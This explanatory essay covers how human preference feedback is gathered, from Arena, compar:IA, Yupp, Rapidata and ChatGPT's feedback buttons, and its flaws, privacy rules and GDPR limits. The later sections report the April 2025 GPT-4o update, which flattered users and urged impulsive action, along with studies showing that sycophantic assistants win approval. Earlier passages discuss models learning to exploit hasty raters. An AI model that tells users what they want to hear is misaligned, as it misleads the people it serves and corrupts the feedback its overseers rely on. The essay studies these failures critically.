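| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

This kind of lucky advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model starts with a lucky 14-point advantage from 3,000 votes and gets 9,000 more votes after its release, about 3.5 points of it remain.

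But companies don't submit 27 identical copies. If ten versions really differ, with a typical spread of 25 points, the best will be about 38 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that gain. Arena considers this good because the test helps the developer find its best model. That is fair if the winning version is more accurate or useful, but if it won by using more emojis, the developer has only found the version that suits Arena's voters. In either case, a company that can test ten versions has an advantage over one that tests only one.

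Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this selective publication. He argued that the practice encourages companies to game the system and hides useful information about how well they build models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

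| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena reports private results only to the developer |
| limit private versions, for example to three at a time | developers may test several, as capacity allows |
| retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | no such requirement |
| choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | all public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
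| list every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes come in. It first planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The final rule removes the effect of luck shown in the table of identical copies, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing among different versions.

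Another rule seems to be a response to the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score published before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

The sampling rules have changed more gradually. LMArena once gave the ten highest-rated models three times the basic weight when choosing models for battles. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current policy omits that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience", so popular models may well continue to appear more often. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but this doesn't even out the amount of data each developer receives.

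### Rigging the vote

Arena's terms ban automated access, bad-faith or excessive votes, and payment for votes. Its main technical protection is keeping the models anonymous, since people can't deliberately favour a company's model if they don't know which one it is. But models have recognisable styles, and their replies may reveal who made them.

A small number of dishonest votes could move a model up the leaderboard. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 honest votes. Another 183 votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 52.9% and its score by 20 points, enough to pass several rivals in a crowded part of the leaderboard. If the model appears in 5% of battles, a cheat would need about 3,700 battles to meet it 183 times, which is a lot for one person but not for a program. Arena therefore has to detect unusual voting patterns, such as an account that always favours the same developer,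 but an honest voter who likes that model's style could produce much the same pattern.

### compar:IA: preferences in French

The French culture ministry and the government's digital directorate opened compar:IA in October 2024 in response to a shortage of French data for training language models. French makes up about 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public dataset from the team that started Chatbot Arena. The service is also meant to teach the public how AI models differ and how much energy they use.

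A visitor ticks a box to agree to the reuse of their data and can then start typing, without creating an account. Two unnamed models reply side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the better model overall. The site then names both models and estimates how much electricity the answers used, based on the length of each answer and the model's size. For proprietary models, the site has to estimate the size too.

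By 7 February 2026 more than 300,000 people had visited the site. They had written over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and cast more than 250,000 votes. Arena has far more votes, at 82 million, but Termignon and colleagues believe compar:IA's collection is among the largest open collections of French prompts and preferences.

Before publication, a language model checks every conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. The team considered blanking out names and addresses instead, but a program can miss some of them, and the rest of the text may still identify the writer. Approved researchers can apply for the unfiltered data.

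The filtered data carries an open licence, but nobody may use answers from proprietary models, or from some open-weight ones, to train other models. DPO needs both answers in a pair, so developers can't use a pair for DPO if either answer is restricted. Of the 104 models available in February, 29 were proprietary. If the site picked models evenly, about 52% of pairs would be free of proprietary answers, and the restrictions on open-weight models would lower that further. Developers can still use the prompts and have their own models answer them, but they would need new votes on those answers.

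Termignon and colleagues found that science and technology accounted for 17.7% of the topics on the service and education for 14.3%, probably because many schools and universities use the site. Bunka.ai, a start-up that analysed over 175,000 of the conversations, found that people mainly wanted to learn something, get advice, create content or look up information. Health questions were mostly requests for advice. In most subjects, people used the models to help with their own work rather than to do the whole task.

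People seem to avoid asking confidential questions from work because anything they write may be published. Termignon and colleagues, who launched compar:IA's leaderboard in November 2025, therefore advise against using it to choose a model for a law firm or a hospital.

The compar:IA team describes the votes as spontaneous because the site offers no pay, rankings or badges, but that may become less true. Pix, a national programme for teaching digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. Pupils who vote because a teacher set the exercise are more like contractors than volunteers, and some will click without reading. Many may have no preference, which would add non-attitudes to the data.

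The published data don't distinguish those pupils from other visitors. The site doesn't ask about age, occupation or education, and its short-term session numbers don't link one visit to the next. This protects people's privacy much better than Pick-a-Pic's permanent user numbers did. But if French speakers split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should address them as *tu* or *vous*, the votes won't show whether the split is related to age or region.

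## Yupp and Rapidata: cash for votes, and votes in place of advertisements

Arena's voters get free use of chatbots but may not take money for their votes. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne's start-up Yupp offered both from June 2025 until it closed in spring 2026. Rapidata places short rating tasks inside mobile apps, where people can do one instead of watching an advertisement, and offers neither money nor chatbot use. Neither company hired its raters, so each needed another way to get people to take part and rate attentively.

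### Credits for picking an answer

Yupp launched with $33 million in funding led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a prompt and saw answers from two of more than 500 AI models side by side. They picked the better answer and gave reasons, such as clarity, depth or accuracy. A digital scratch card then revealed how many credits they had earned. Users spent credits on each prompt and could exchange the rest for money or cryptocurrency.

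Reviewers recorded the prices at different times. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* gives the exchange rate, the value of the cards and the limits on payouts. Christopher's *Yupp* (2025) gives the early price of a prompt, and Make Tech Easier gives later prices. *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's blog post, gives the referral bonus.

| Item | Credits | Value in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, June 2025 | 50 | 5 cents |
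| Private chat, later | about 100 | 10 cents |
| Public chat, later | about 50 | 5 cents |
| Scratch card | usually 0 to 250 | up to 25 cents |
| Bringing in a new user | 5,000, plus 2,500 for the new user | $7.50 |
| Most a user could cash out in a day | 10,000 | $10 |
| Most a user could cash out in a month | 50,000 | $50 |

If cards averaged 125 credits and prompts cost 50, a user gained 7.5 cents per round. Someone who spent two minutes reading and comparing the answers would make $2.25 an hour, which fits the $1 to $5 that Tom's Guide estimated. Its reviewer made $6 in about half an hour. At 7.5 cents a round, that would take 80 rounds, or one every 22 seconds, so some of the money probably came from new-user credits or bonuses.

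### Paying for quality and keeping out farmers

Yupp said it gave more credits for better feedback. It needed to, because under a flat reward a fast clicker who took 22 seconds per card would earn more than five times as much per hour as a careful reader who took two minutes. To remove that advantage, Yupp would have had to pay the fast clicker an average of about 64 credits per card, roughly half as much as the careful reader.

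Recognising good feedback is the hard part. The Tom's Guide reviewer noticed that choosing more feedback options brought more credits, but found the amounts too random to be sure. If Yupp did reward the number of reasons, a user could earn more by ticking boxes than by reading the responses. A written explanation is better evidence of care, but users could have had one of Yupp's hundreds of chatbots write it.

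Reward hunters started looking for the rule at once. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) appeared the day after the launch and told readers to "think like Yupp, not like a bot". It recommended giving rich, consistent feedback and trying many features over mindless repetition. Yupp wanted the same from honest users, so the guide may have done some good, but people who followed it were still trying to look like good raters.

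Random rewards make such guides less useful, because it takes many cards to learn what pays. The randomness also makes it harder for honest users to learn which feedback is useful. Christopher liked the product but called the sporadic payouts frustrating.

Yupp's other defences limited how much a cheat could take. Users had to sign in with a Google account, save up at least 5,000 or 6,000 credits before withdrawing any, and be active for a while before the option to withdraw appeared. Each account could withdraw at most $50 in cash a month, but somebody with 100 accounts could still withdraw $5,000. The referral bonus gave people a reason to open more accounts, because one successful invitation was worth as much as 100 ordinary rounds. Yupp didn't offer referrals to everyone, and new users in particular often didn't get them.

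Money also influenced what people asked. Tom's Guide told readers that coding, image generation and logic puzzles tended to bring higher rewards. A user who followed this advice might submit a puzzle they had no interest in solving, and then have little reason to care which model solved it better. The rewards put at risk the "genuine preferences during real interactions" that Christopher had praised Yupp for capturing.

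### What Yupp sold and why it closed

Yupp sold its users' feedback to AI companies, which could use it to evaluate models or train them with RLHF or DPO. a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* describes each choice as a digitally signed "packet" of preference data. Christopher says Yupp recorded these packets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The company also published a leaderboard based on the votes.

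A signature can prove which account sent a vote and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the person read both answers. The investors' claim that nobody could manipulate the rewards or results was therefore much too strong, because the ledger would preserve any false votes that a cheat submitted.

According to Make Tech Easier, Yupp said in fine print on a profile form, shown after the first prompt, that it might share chats with "third-party AI model providers". Chats were private by default, but only in the sense that other users couldn't see them. Making a chat public halved its price, so Yupp was in effect offering users about five cents to let strangers read it.

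In March 2026 Gupta announced on X that Yupp was closing. The site stayed open until 15 April so that users could download their data, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. According to a press report reposted by Infinity Compliance, Yupp had signed up more than 1.3 million users and had several AI laboratories as paying customers, but its core product hadn't gained enough traction. Gupta mainly blamed the rise of agents, which combine models with memory, outside services and other tools, and wrote that "the future is not just models but agentic systems."

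A user can compare two recipes in a minute, but to compare two agents that have each spent an hour reorganising a company's accounts, the user has to check the accounts. Side-by-side votes therefore capture less of what such agents do.

But it can't be the whole explanation, because Arena's annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Arena had started two years earlier, had a better-known leaderboard and paid nothing for votes. Yupp had to pay for both the models and the rewards, so its costs rose with its popularity. At the monthly maximum, its 1.3 million users could have cashed out $65 million a month, nearly twice what the company had raised, though actual payouts must have been far lower, since Yupp had money left to return to its investors. The user count is weak evidence of demand for the data, because people will sign up for free chatbots and a little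 cash whether or not any laboratory wants their votes.

### A rating task instead of an advertisement

Jason Corkill started Rapidata after studying at ETH Zurich, where waiting weeks for people to label data had repeatedly held up his work in robotics and computer vision. The company reaches people through other firms' apps, such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, according to VentureBeat. When an advertisement is due, users can watch it or spend a few seconds on a rating task instead. Corkill says that 50% to 60% of users choose the task. Rapidata says it reaches 15 to 20 million people and can collect 1.5 million answers an hour.

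A client can order comparisons with a few lines of code. *On-Demand Human Preference Data for AI Training* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2024) demonstrates this with pictures from two image generators, Flux.1 [pro] and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The client uploads the pictures and prompts, writes a question such as "Which image fits the description better?" and sets the number of answers per pair, here 15. An order for 40 pairs, or 600 answers, should take less than ten minutes.

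This speed lets clients ask people about outputs while a model is still training. Corkill told VentureBeat that a few clients have the training program request human answers directly, without waiting for a batch of labels, and adjust the model straight away. Fresh judgements should help, since Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent went wrong when the researchers stopped collecting them. But a model can also learn to exploit people who look at its output for only a few seconds, for example by making pictures that are striking at first glance and wrong in the details. VentureBeat's claim that this approach prevents reward hacking is therefore too strong.

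### Testing and weighting the raters

Raters who want to get back to a game have an incentive to tap the first picture without considering the other. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) describes how Rapidata checks for this in several stages. New raters first answer questions with known answers. Rapidata then mixes gold-standard questions into their ordinary tasks and keeps a running score for each person, corrected for guessing. It sends the client each answer with the rater's current score, so the client can ignore answers from low scorers or give them less weight.

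Teikari, who works for Rapidata, doesn't give the formula for the score. A standard correction for questions with two options is

score = (share correct − 0.5) / 0.5

A rater who gets 95% right scores 0.9, and one who taps at random scores about zero. If raters make their mistakes independently, the best weight for each vote on a factual question is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's chance of being right

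This gives a rater who is 95% accurate a weight of 2.94, one who is 70% accurate a weight of 0.85, and one who taps at random a weight of zero. One 95% rater therefore outweighs three 70% raters who all choose the other picture.

These weights are only as accurate as the estimate of p, and someone who answers briefly between two levels of a game provides little evidence for it. A person who has answered nine of ten gold-standard questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The estimate becomes more reliable for people who keep coming back.

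### Three hundred questions on two platforms

In August 2026 Teikari published a comparison between Rapidata and Prolific, which verifies the identities of its paid participants. People on both platforms answered the same 300 questions, choosing which of two images matched a short line of text. The questions required no special knowledge but did require a careful look. In one, the mismatched image showed the wrong number of ducks.

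On Prolific, 150 people each answered 20 questions, which gave ten answers per question. Rapidata collected 50 per question.

| | Prolific | Rapidata |
|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 5,103 |
| Answers | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Time until the last answer | 66 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Single answers that were correct | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| Price of 1,000 answers | $76 | $4 |
| Price of 1,000 majority labels, at least 99.5% correct | $228 | $28 |

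The paid participants were clearly more accurate. If Rapidata's attentive raters were as good as Prolific's participants and the rest guessed, about 13% of Rapidata's answers would be guesses. Rapidata's 91.6% comes from what Teikari calls the unfiltered crowd, so the comparison doesn't show how much the running scores would have helped.

Rapidata sells one of the two products, and it chose a task that suits its own product. An advertising slot works for questions that take a few seconds and need no expertise, but not for comparing two legal summaries. However, Rapidata published all the data, so others can check the results.

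Some of the advantage also depends on how Teikari counted. Rapidata's claim to be 70 times faster is based on the time until Prolific's last answer, but 95% of Prolific's answers had arrived within ten minutes. By that measure, Rapidata was about 11 times faster. Prolific's participants also finished sooner than expected, which raised their pay from the planned £19.40 an hour to about £25.67. With a better estimate of the time, 1,000 answers on Prolific would have cost roughly $57, still 14 times Rapidata's price, if the platform's fees fell in proportion. On the other hand, the prices leave out about 16 hours of engineering that Rapidata spent building a web page and a scoring server for the Prolific study.

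### Why five votes beat one

Rapidata recommends collecting at least five answers per question and taking the majority. If each rater is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever five, four or three of them are:

P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

At p = 0.916, the probabilities that five, four or three of five Rapidata answers are right are 64.5%, 29.6% and 5.4%. The majority is therefore right 99.48% of the time, just under the 99.5% in the table. Five Rapidata answers cost 2 cents, while one Prolific answer costs 7.6 cents and is right 98% of the time. The price of $28 corresponds to seven answers per label, while three were enough on Prolific.

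The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters get 95% right on nine questions out of ten, but only 61% on the tenth, perhaps because reeds hide one of the ducks. The average is still 91.6%, but a majority of five is right only 96.9% of the time. Some of Teikari's questions were evidently harder than others, because Rapidata's crowd needed 23 answers per question to get all 300 right. If the questions had been equally hard, 13 answers each would almost always have been enough.

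Extra votes make the majority less accurate when most people make the same mistake. If only 40% of raters see the hidden duck, a majority of five gets the answer right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. This didn't happen in Teikari's test, where neither crowd's full vote was wrong on any question, but it is more likely when a false answer sounds convincing. Gupta had argued for Yupp by saying that one user's feedback might be unreliable but that millions of users together gave a powerful signal. Pooling votes does correct for accidental clicks, but if a million users share a weakness for confident prose, the result will favour confident answers even when they are wrong.

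### Whose taste wins the vote

A majority vote can correct raters' mistakes when a question has a right answer, such as how many ducks are in a picture. When raters choose the more beautiful of two lighthouses, the vote estimates which one most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer A, a panel of five will choose A 84% of the time and a panel of 15 will do so 95% of the time. The larger panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably, but the 30% who prefer B haven't made a mistake.

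Rapidata supplies the vote count for every pair, so a client can see how many people voted with the minority, but not who they were. Clients can also direct an order to particular countries, languages and demographic groups, for example to compare answers from France and Japan. However, someone has to suspect a difference before the client can test for it, and then decide which group's answer should shape the product.

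Fitting a generator to one person's taste would be even harder. Rapidata keeps an ID for each rater, but the median rater in the August test gave three answers. Midjourney asks for 40 to start a profile.

Scoring annotators' reliability with questions about beauty would penalise unusual taste, as HPDv3's entrance test did. Having them count ducks is fairer because it tests whether they are paying attention, regardless of their taste.

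The crowd is also limited to people who use these apps and would rather rate pictures than watch an advertisement. Their tastes may differ from those of the 40% to 50% who choose the advertisement, and from those of people who pay for a version without advertisements.

### A fair exchange or unpaid work?

Rapidata's clients pay for distribution, and its raters receive no money. Teikari presents this as a strength, because unpaid raters have less reason to game the system. Midjourney suspended its free hours after widespread abuse, which supports that argument. However, a rater who wants to return to a game still has a reason to hurry.

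Corkill argues in defence that advertising also sells the user's attention. Advertisers buy "eyeballs", whereas Rapidata asks for an opinion. The exchange looks harmless for an individual user. If an advertisement lasts 30 seconds and three comparisons take 18, the user saves 12 seconds. Nobody depends on the task for a living, as some of Outlier's contractors do on theirs.

Prolific's participants took under six seconds per question. At six seconds each, the 1.5 million answers that Rapidata can collect in an hour would take people a total of 2,500 hours. Clients pay $4 for 1,000 answers, which is $2.40 per hour of answering time, and none of that money goes to the people who answer. Christopher describes giving AI companies feedback without compensation as "essentially doing unpaid labor", and the phrase fits Rapidata's respondents at least as well.

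The 50% to 60% who choose the task are making a pairwise preference judgement between it and the advertisement. Their choice shows only that they disliked the task less, and an app could raise the percentage by making its advertisements longer.

Still, "exploitation" seems too strong a word for a few voluntary taps when the user can refuse each time and saves time by accepting. Paying everyone in cash would also bring back Yupp's problem with farmers, and each rater would earn only about a cent per session. An app could share the benefit in other ways, such as by giving raters a longer stretch without interruptions.

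Consent is the weaker part of the arrangement. According to Corkill, the app asks whether the user would rather "annotate some data, give feedback". Users can tell from this that their answers have some use, but not which company is buying them or what they will train. Someone might gladly help a language-learning app improve its voices but refuse to help a company they dislike build an image generator, and they can't make that choice unless the offer names the client or at least the purpose. Adding a line such as "Your answer will help train an image generator" would solve most of this problem.

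This is more serious for children, many of whom use puzzle games and language apps. A ten-year-old can tap the better picture without understanding that a company will sell the answer. VentureBeat reports that Rapidata tracks raters through anonymised IDs and doesn't collect personal identities, but the article doesn't mention minors or any age limit. Anonymising children's IDs doesn't stop them from seeing unsuitable pictures or from working for a company whose customers would never knowingly hire a child. If clients can select raters by age band, Rapidata already has the information it would need to exclude children.

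## ChatGPT: preference feedback from ordinary use

Rapidata interrupts a game to ask for an opinion, whereas the makers of consumer chatbots can ask their users about answers to the users' own questions. Of the three main ways ChatGPT users give feedback, only choosing between two answers is a pairwise preference judgement. The other two are pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and asking for another answer.

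### Choosing, rating and trying again

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to one prompt side by side. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the accompanying message: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" Google occasionally does the same in AI Studio, its site for developers.

These choices suit the Bradley-Terry model, but not everyone cooperates. The forum poster deletes the chat whenever the question appears, because they don't want to test the product for free. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, another user complains that the narrow columns cut off long answers and that the question interrupts their work. Some such users will click either answer to dismiss the question, which adds non-attitudes to the data.

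A thumb rates a single answer. A developer could turn thumbs into pairs by matching a liked answer with a disliked one, but two users rarely type the same prompt. If the prompts differ, the pair partly records which question was easier. The alternative is to model the thumb itself:

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t))), where s is the answer's score and t is the user's threshold

The problem of strict and generous raters also arises here. An answer with a score of 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from a user whose threshold is 0, but only 27% of the time from a user whose threshold is 2.

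The formula also covers only people who click. Suppose an answer satisfies 80% of users, and that 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up while 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Only 44% of the thumbs will be positive. If a warmer tone then leads twice as many satisfied users to click, the figure rises to 62%, even though the answer still satisfies 80% of users.

Asking for another answer is the hardest signal to interpret. The user may dislike the first answer, or like it and want a second idea, and they haven't seen the new one yet. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT users in 2023 could then mark the new answer as better, worse or the same. This produced a pairwise comparison with ties, but one biased towards the new answer. If people ask again only after the worst fifth of answers, a fresh answer from the same model will beat the old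 one 90% of the time. Such pairs can help to train a reward model, but they would make any new version of the chatbot look like an improvement. According to a reply to ZhurinovBeket in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, the "Try again" button now replaces the earlier answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

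In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

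An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a model starts out giving honest and flattering replies equally often, and the main signal scores the honest reply 0.4 higher. One change cuts that lead by 0.25 and another cuts it by 0.2. Under the RLHF solution given earlier, which multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(score/β), training at β = 0.1 has these results:

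| Changes included | Honest reply's lead | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.40 | 2% |
| the first | 0.15 | 18% |
| the second | 0.20 | 12% |
| both | −0.05 | 62% |

With either change alone, the model still usually gives the honest reply. A test that counted flattering replies would have detected the rise from 2% to 18%, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

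OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives results for a model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and how much people use the model.

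But the trial couldn't be an independent check on the thumbs signal, because a model that has learned to earn more thumbs-ups will probably earn more in a trial too. Side-by-side choices wouldn't have helped either if people prefer answers that agree with them. A trial with ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

The best warning came from the expert testers, experienced staff who spend a lot of time chatting with each model before its release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company weighed these vague concerns against good test results and happy users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

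The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI would block good updates too if every vague unease could stop a release. Still, unlike the trial users, the testers were judging the model against the company's own rules for its behaviour.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems, including those of personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer some models to volunteers first and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

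### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users approve of a more accurate assistant. They gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy first, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a fourth had no special instructions. They first measured how often three of these versions agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often those versions answered factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pushing a different answer.

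| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| no special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one randomly assigned version. Another 198 got feedback on two emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the one without special instructions. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version had helped.

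People didn't rate the strongly sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with them so often. They did give the model lower ratings when it was more independent.

The study doesn't show anyone choosing a false answer over a true one, because the accuracy figures come from a separate test, each person rated only one version, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer. Some people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its accuracy.

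*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to a preference judgement. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. If the other two were equally popular, a reward model trained on these choices would predict that people prefer the sycophantic AI to either of them 71% of the time.

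People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking "Which response do you prefer?" lets users reward the answer that felt nicest. The same people might give different labels if asked which answer was more useful.

Focusing on long-term satisfaction may not reduce sycophancy as OpenAI hoped, depending on how the company measures it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Compared with the other group, those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right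 and were 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. If OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people come back, it could still reward sycophancy.

### What users know that hired raters don't

User feedback is still worth using because ChatGPT users, unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, know what they wanted from a prompt and can often find out whether the code runs or the recipe works. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that the company trained reward models on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with labelled comparisons, and that these models made GPT-4 invent facts less often than GPT-3.5.

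Ordinary use also yields far more labels than a company could get by hiring annotators. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down once a week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 labels a week. User feedback also helped reveal the GPT-4o problem within days of release, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

The people who give feedback aren't a cross-section of users. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, while 29% had written a comment. Over three-quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. These figures don't describe ChatGPT's users in general, because the researchers recruited partly through AI forums and sought people who had given feedback. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives among those who wrote comments. Cooper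 and Zafiroglu argue that the buttons limit what people contribute, because users can't discuss an answer with one another or revise a rating later.

It is safer to use thumbs-down ratings to find answers worth investigating than to train the model on them directly. A reviewer who reads 100 disliked answers can separate the false ones from the true but unwelcome ones, whereas a reward signal built from the same ratings pushes the model away from both. The drawback is that the reviewer has to read the conversations.

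### What a thumb gives away

Unlike Midjourney, the three main chatbot companies explain what happens to feedback. At each of them, a single feedback click can partly undo a user's decision to opt out of training.

The table covers personal accounts. Its sources are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its accompanying answers from October 2026.

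| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When ordinary chats may train models | by default | if the user allows it | while "Keep activity" is on |
| What opting out covers | new chats | old and new chats, in future training | future chats |
| How long the company keeps chats it may train on | no fixed period | up to 5 years, de-identified | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person reviews them |
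| What feedback releases after opting out | the whole conversation | the whole conversation | the feedback and context, including the last 24 hours of chats |
| How long it keeps the feedback | no fixed period | 5 years | up to 3 years if reviewed |

Google's rule covers the most data. If a user who has turned off "Keep activity" asks about a blood test in the morning and gives a thumbs-up to a soup recipe in another chat that evening, Google may collect both chats, along with any files or data from connected apps in them. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the thumbs-up would make only the recipe chat available. Anthropic also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

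Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users switched the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the move to an opt-out default as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. But they had to uncheck a box to refuse, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported. Anyone who clicked through the notice without reading it agreed to training and to five years' storage instead of 30 days.

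Anthropic's help page says that the company "may" train on feedback, but the version of its consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas says that it "will use" material for training when a user gives feedback on it, even if that user has opted out.

OpenAI's help pages are less clear about what happens when an opted-out ChatGPT user chooses between two answers. They give thumbs as an example of feedback and don't mention side-by-side choices. However, ChatGPT presents the choice as feedback, so it is safer to assume that answering releases the conversation for training too.

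Opting out has other exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in its special-access cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic may train on conversations it flags for safety review. Google may still turn chats into anonymised data and use it to improve its services.

### European law and the limits of withdrawal

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data and to tell people how it uses them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down linked to someone's account is personal data, and so is the conversation in which they gave it.

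The first is consent, which must be informed, specific, freely given and shown by a deliberate act, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The user can withdraw consent at any time, though this doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

The other ground, legitimate interests, doesn't require permission. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's rights don't outweigh it. Users can object, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

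According to its *Europe privacy policy* of August 2026, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training, including on conversations that users release by giving feedback. Chiara (2025), writing about the Italian regulator's case against OpenAI, reports that the company assessed whether this basis applied and gave users ways to opt out and object. Google also relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with chats, but asks for consent before using audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video mode.

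So OpenAI doesn't treat a thumb as legal consent. That makes the feedback exception harder to defend, because a person who has refused training and then presses thumbs-up has said that they liked an answer, not that they now agree to training. Few people will have read the help page that explains the difference. A notice when they click would let them choose whether to allow training.

Anthropic says it won't use a chat in future training if the user turns off Claude's training setting or deletes the chat before training starts. If training has already started, the data stay in that run and in any finished model.

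Each label changes the model's parameters slightly, and every later change starts from the result, so a label can't be deleted as a separate entry. The only sure way to remove one person's influence is to train the model again without their data. Removing a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down hardly matters, since one label in 500,000 has almost no effect. Removing the conversation matters more if it contains a name or a diagnosis that a model might later repeat. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but European regulators assess case by case whether a trained model still contains any.

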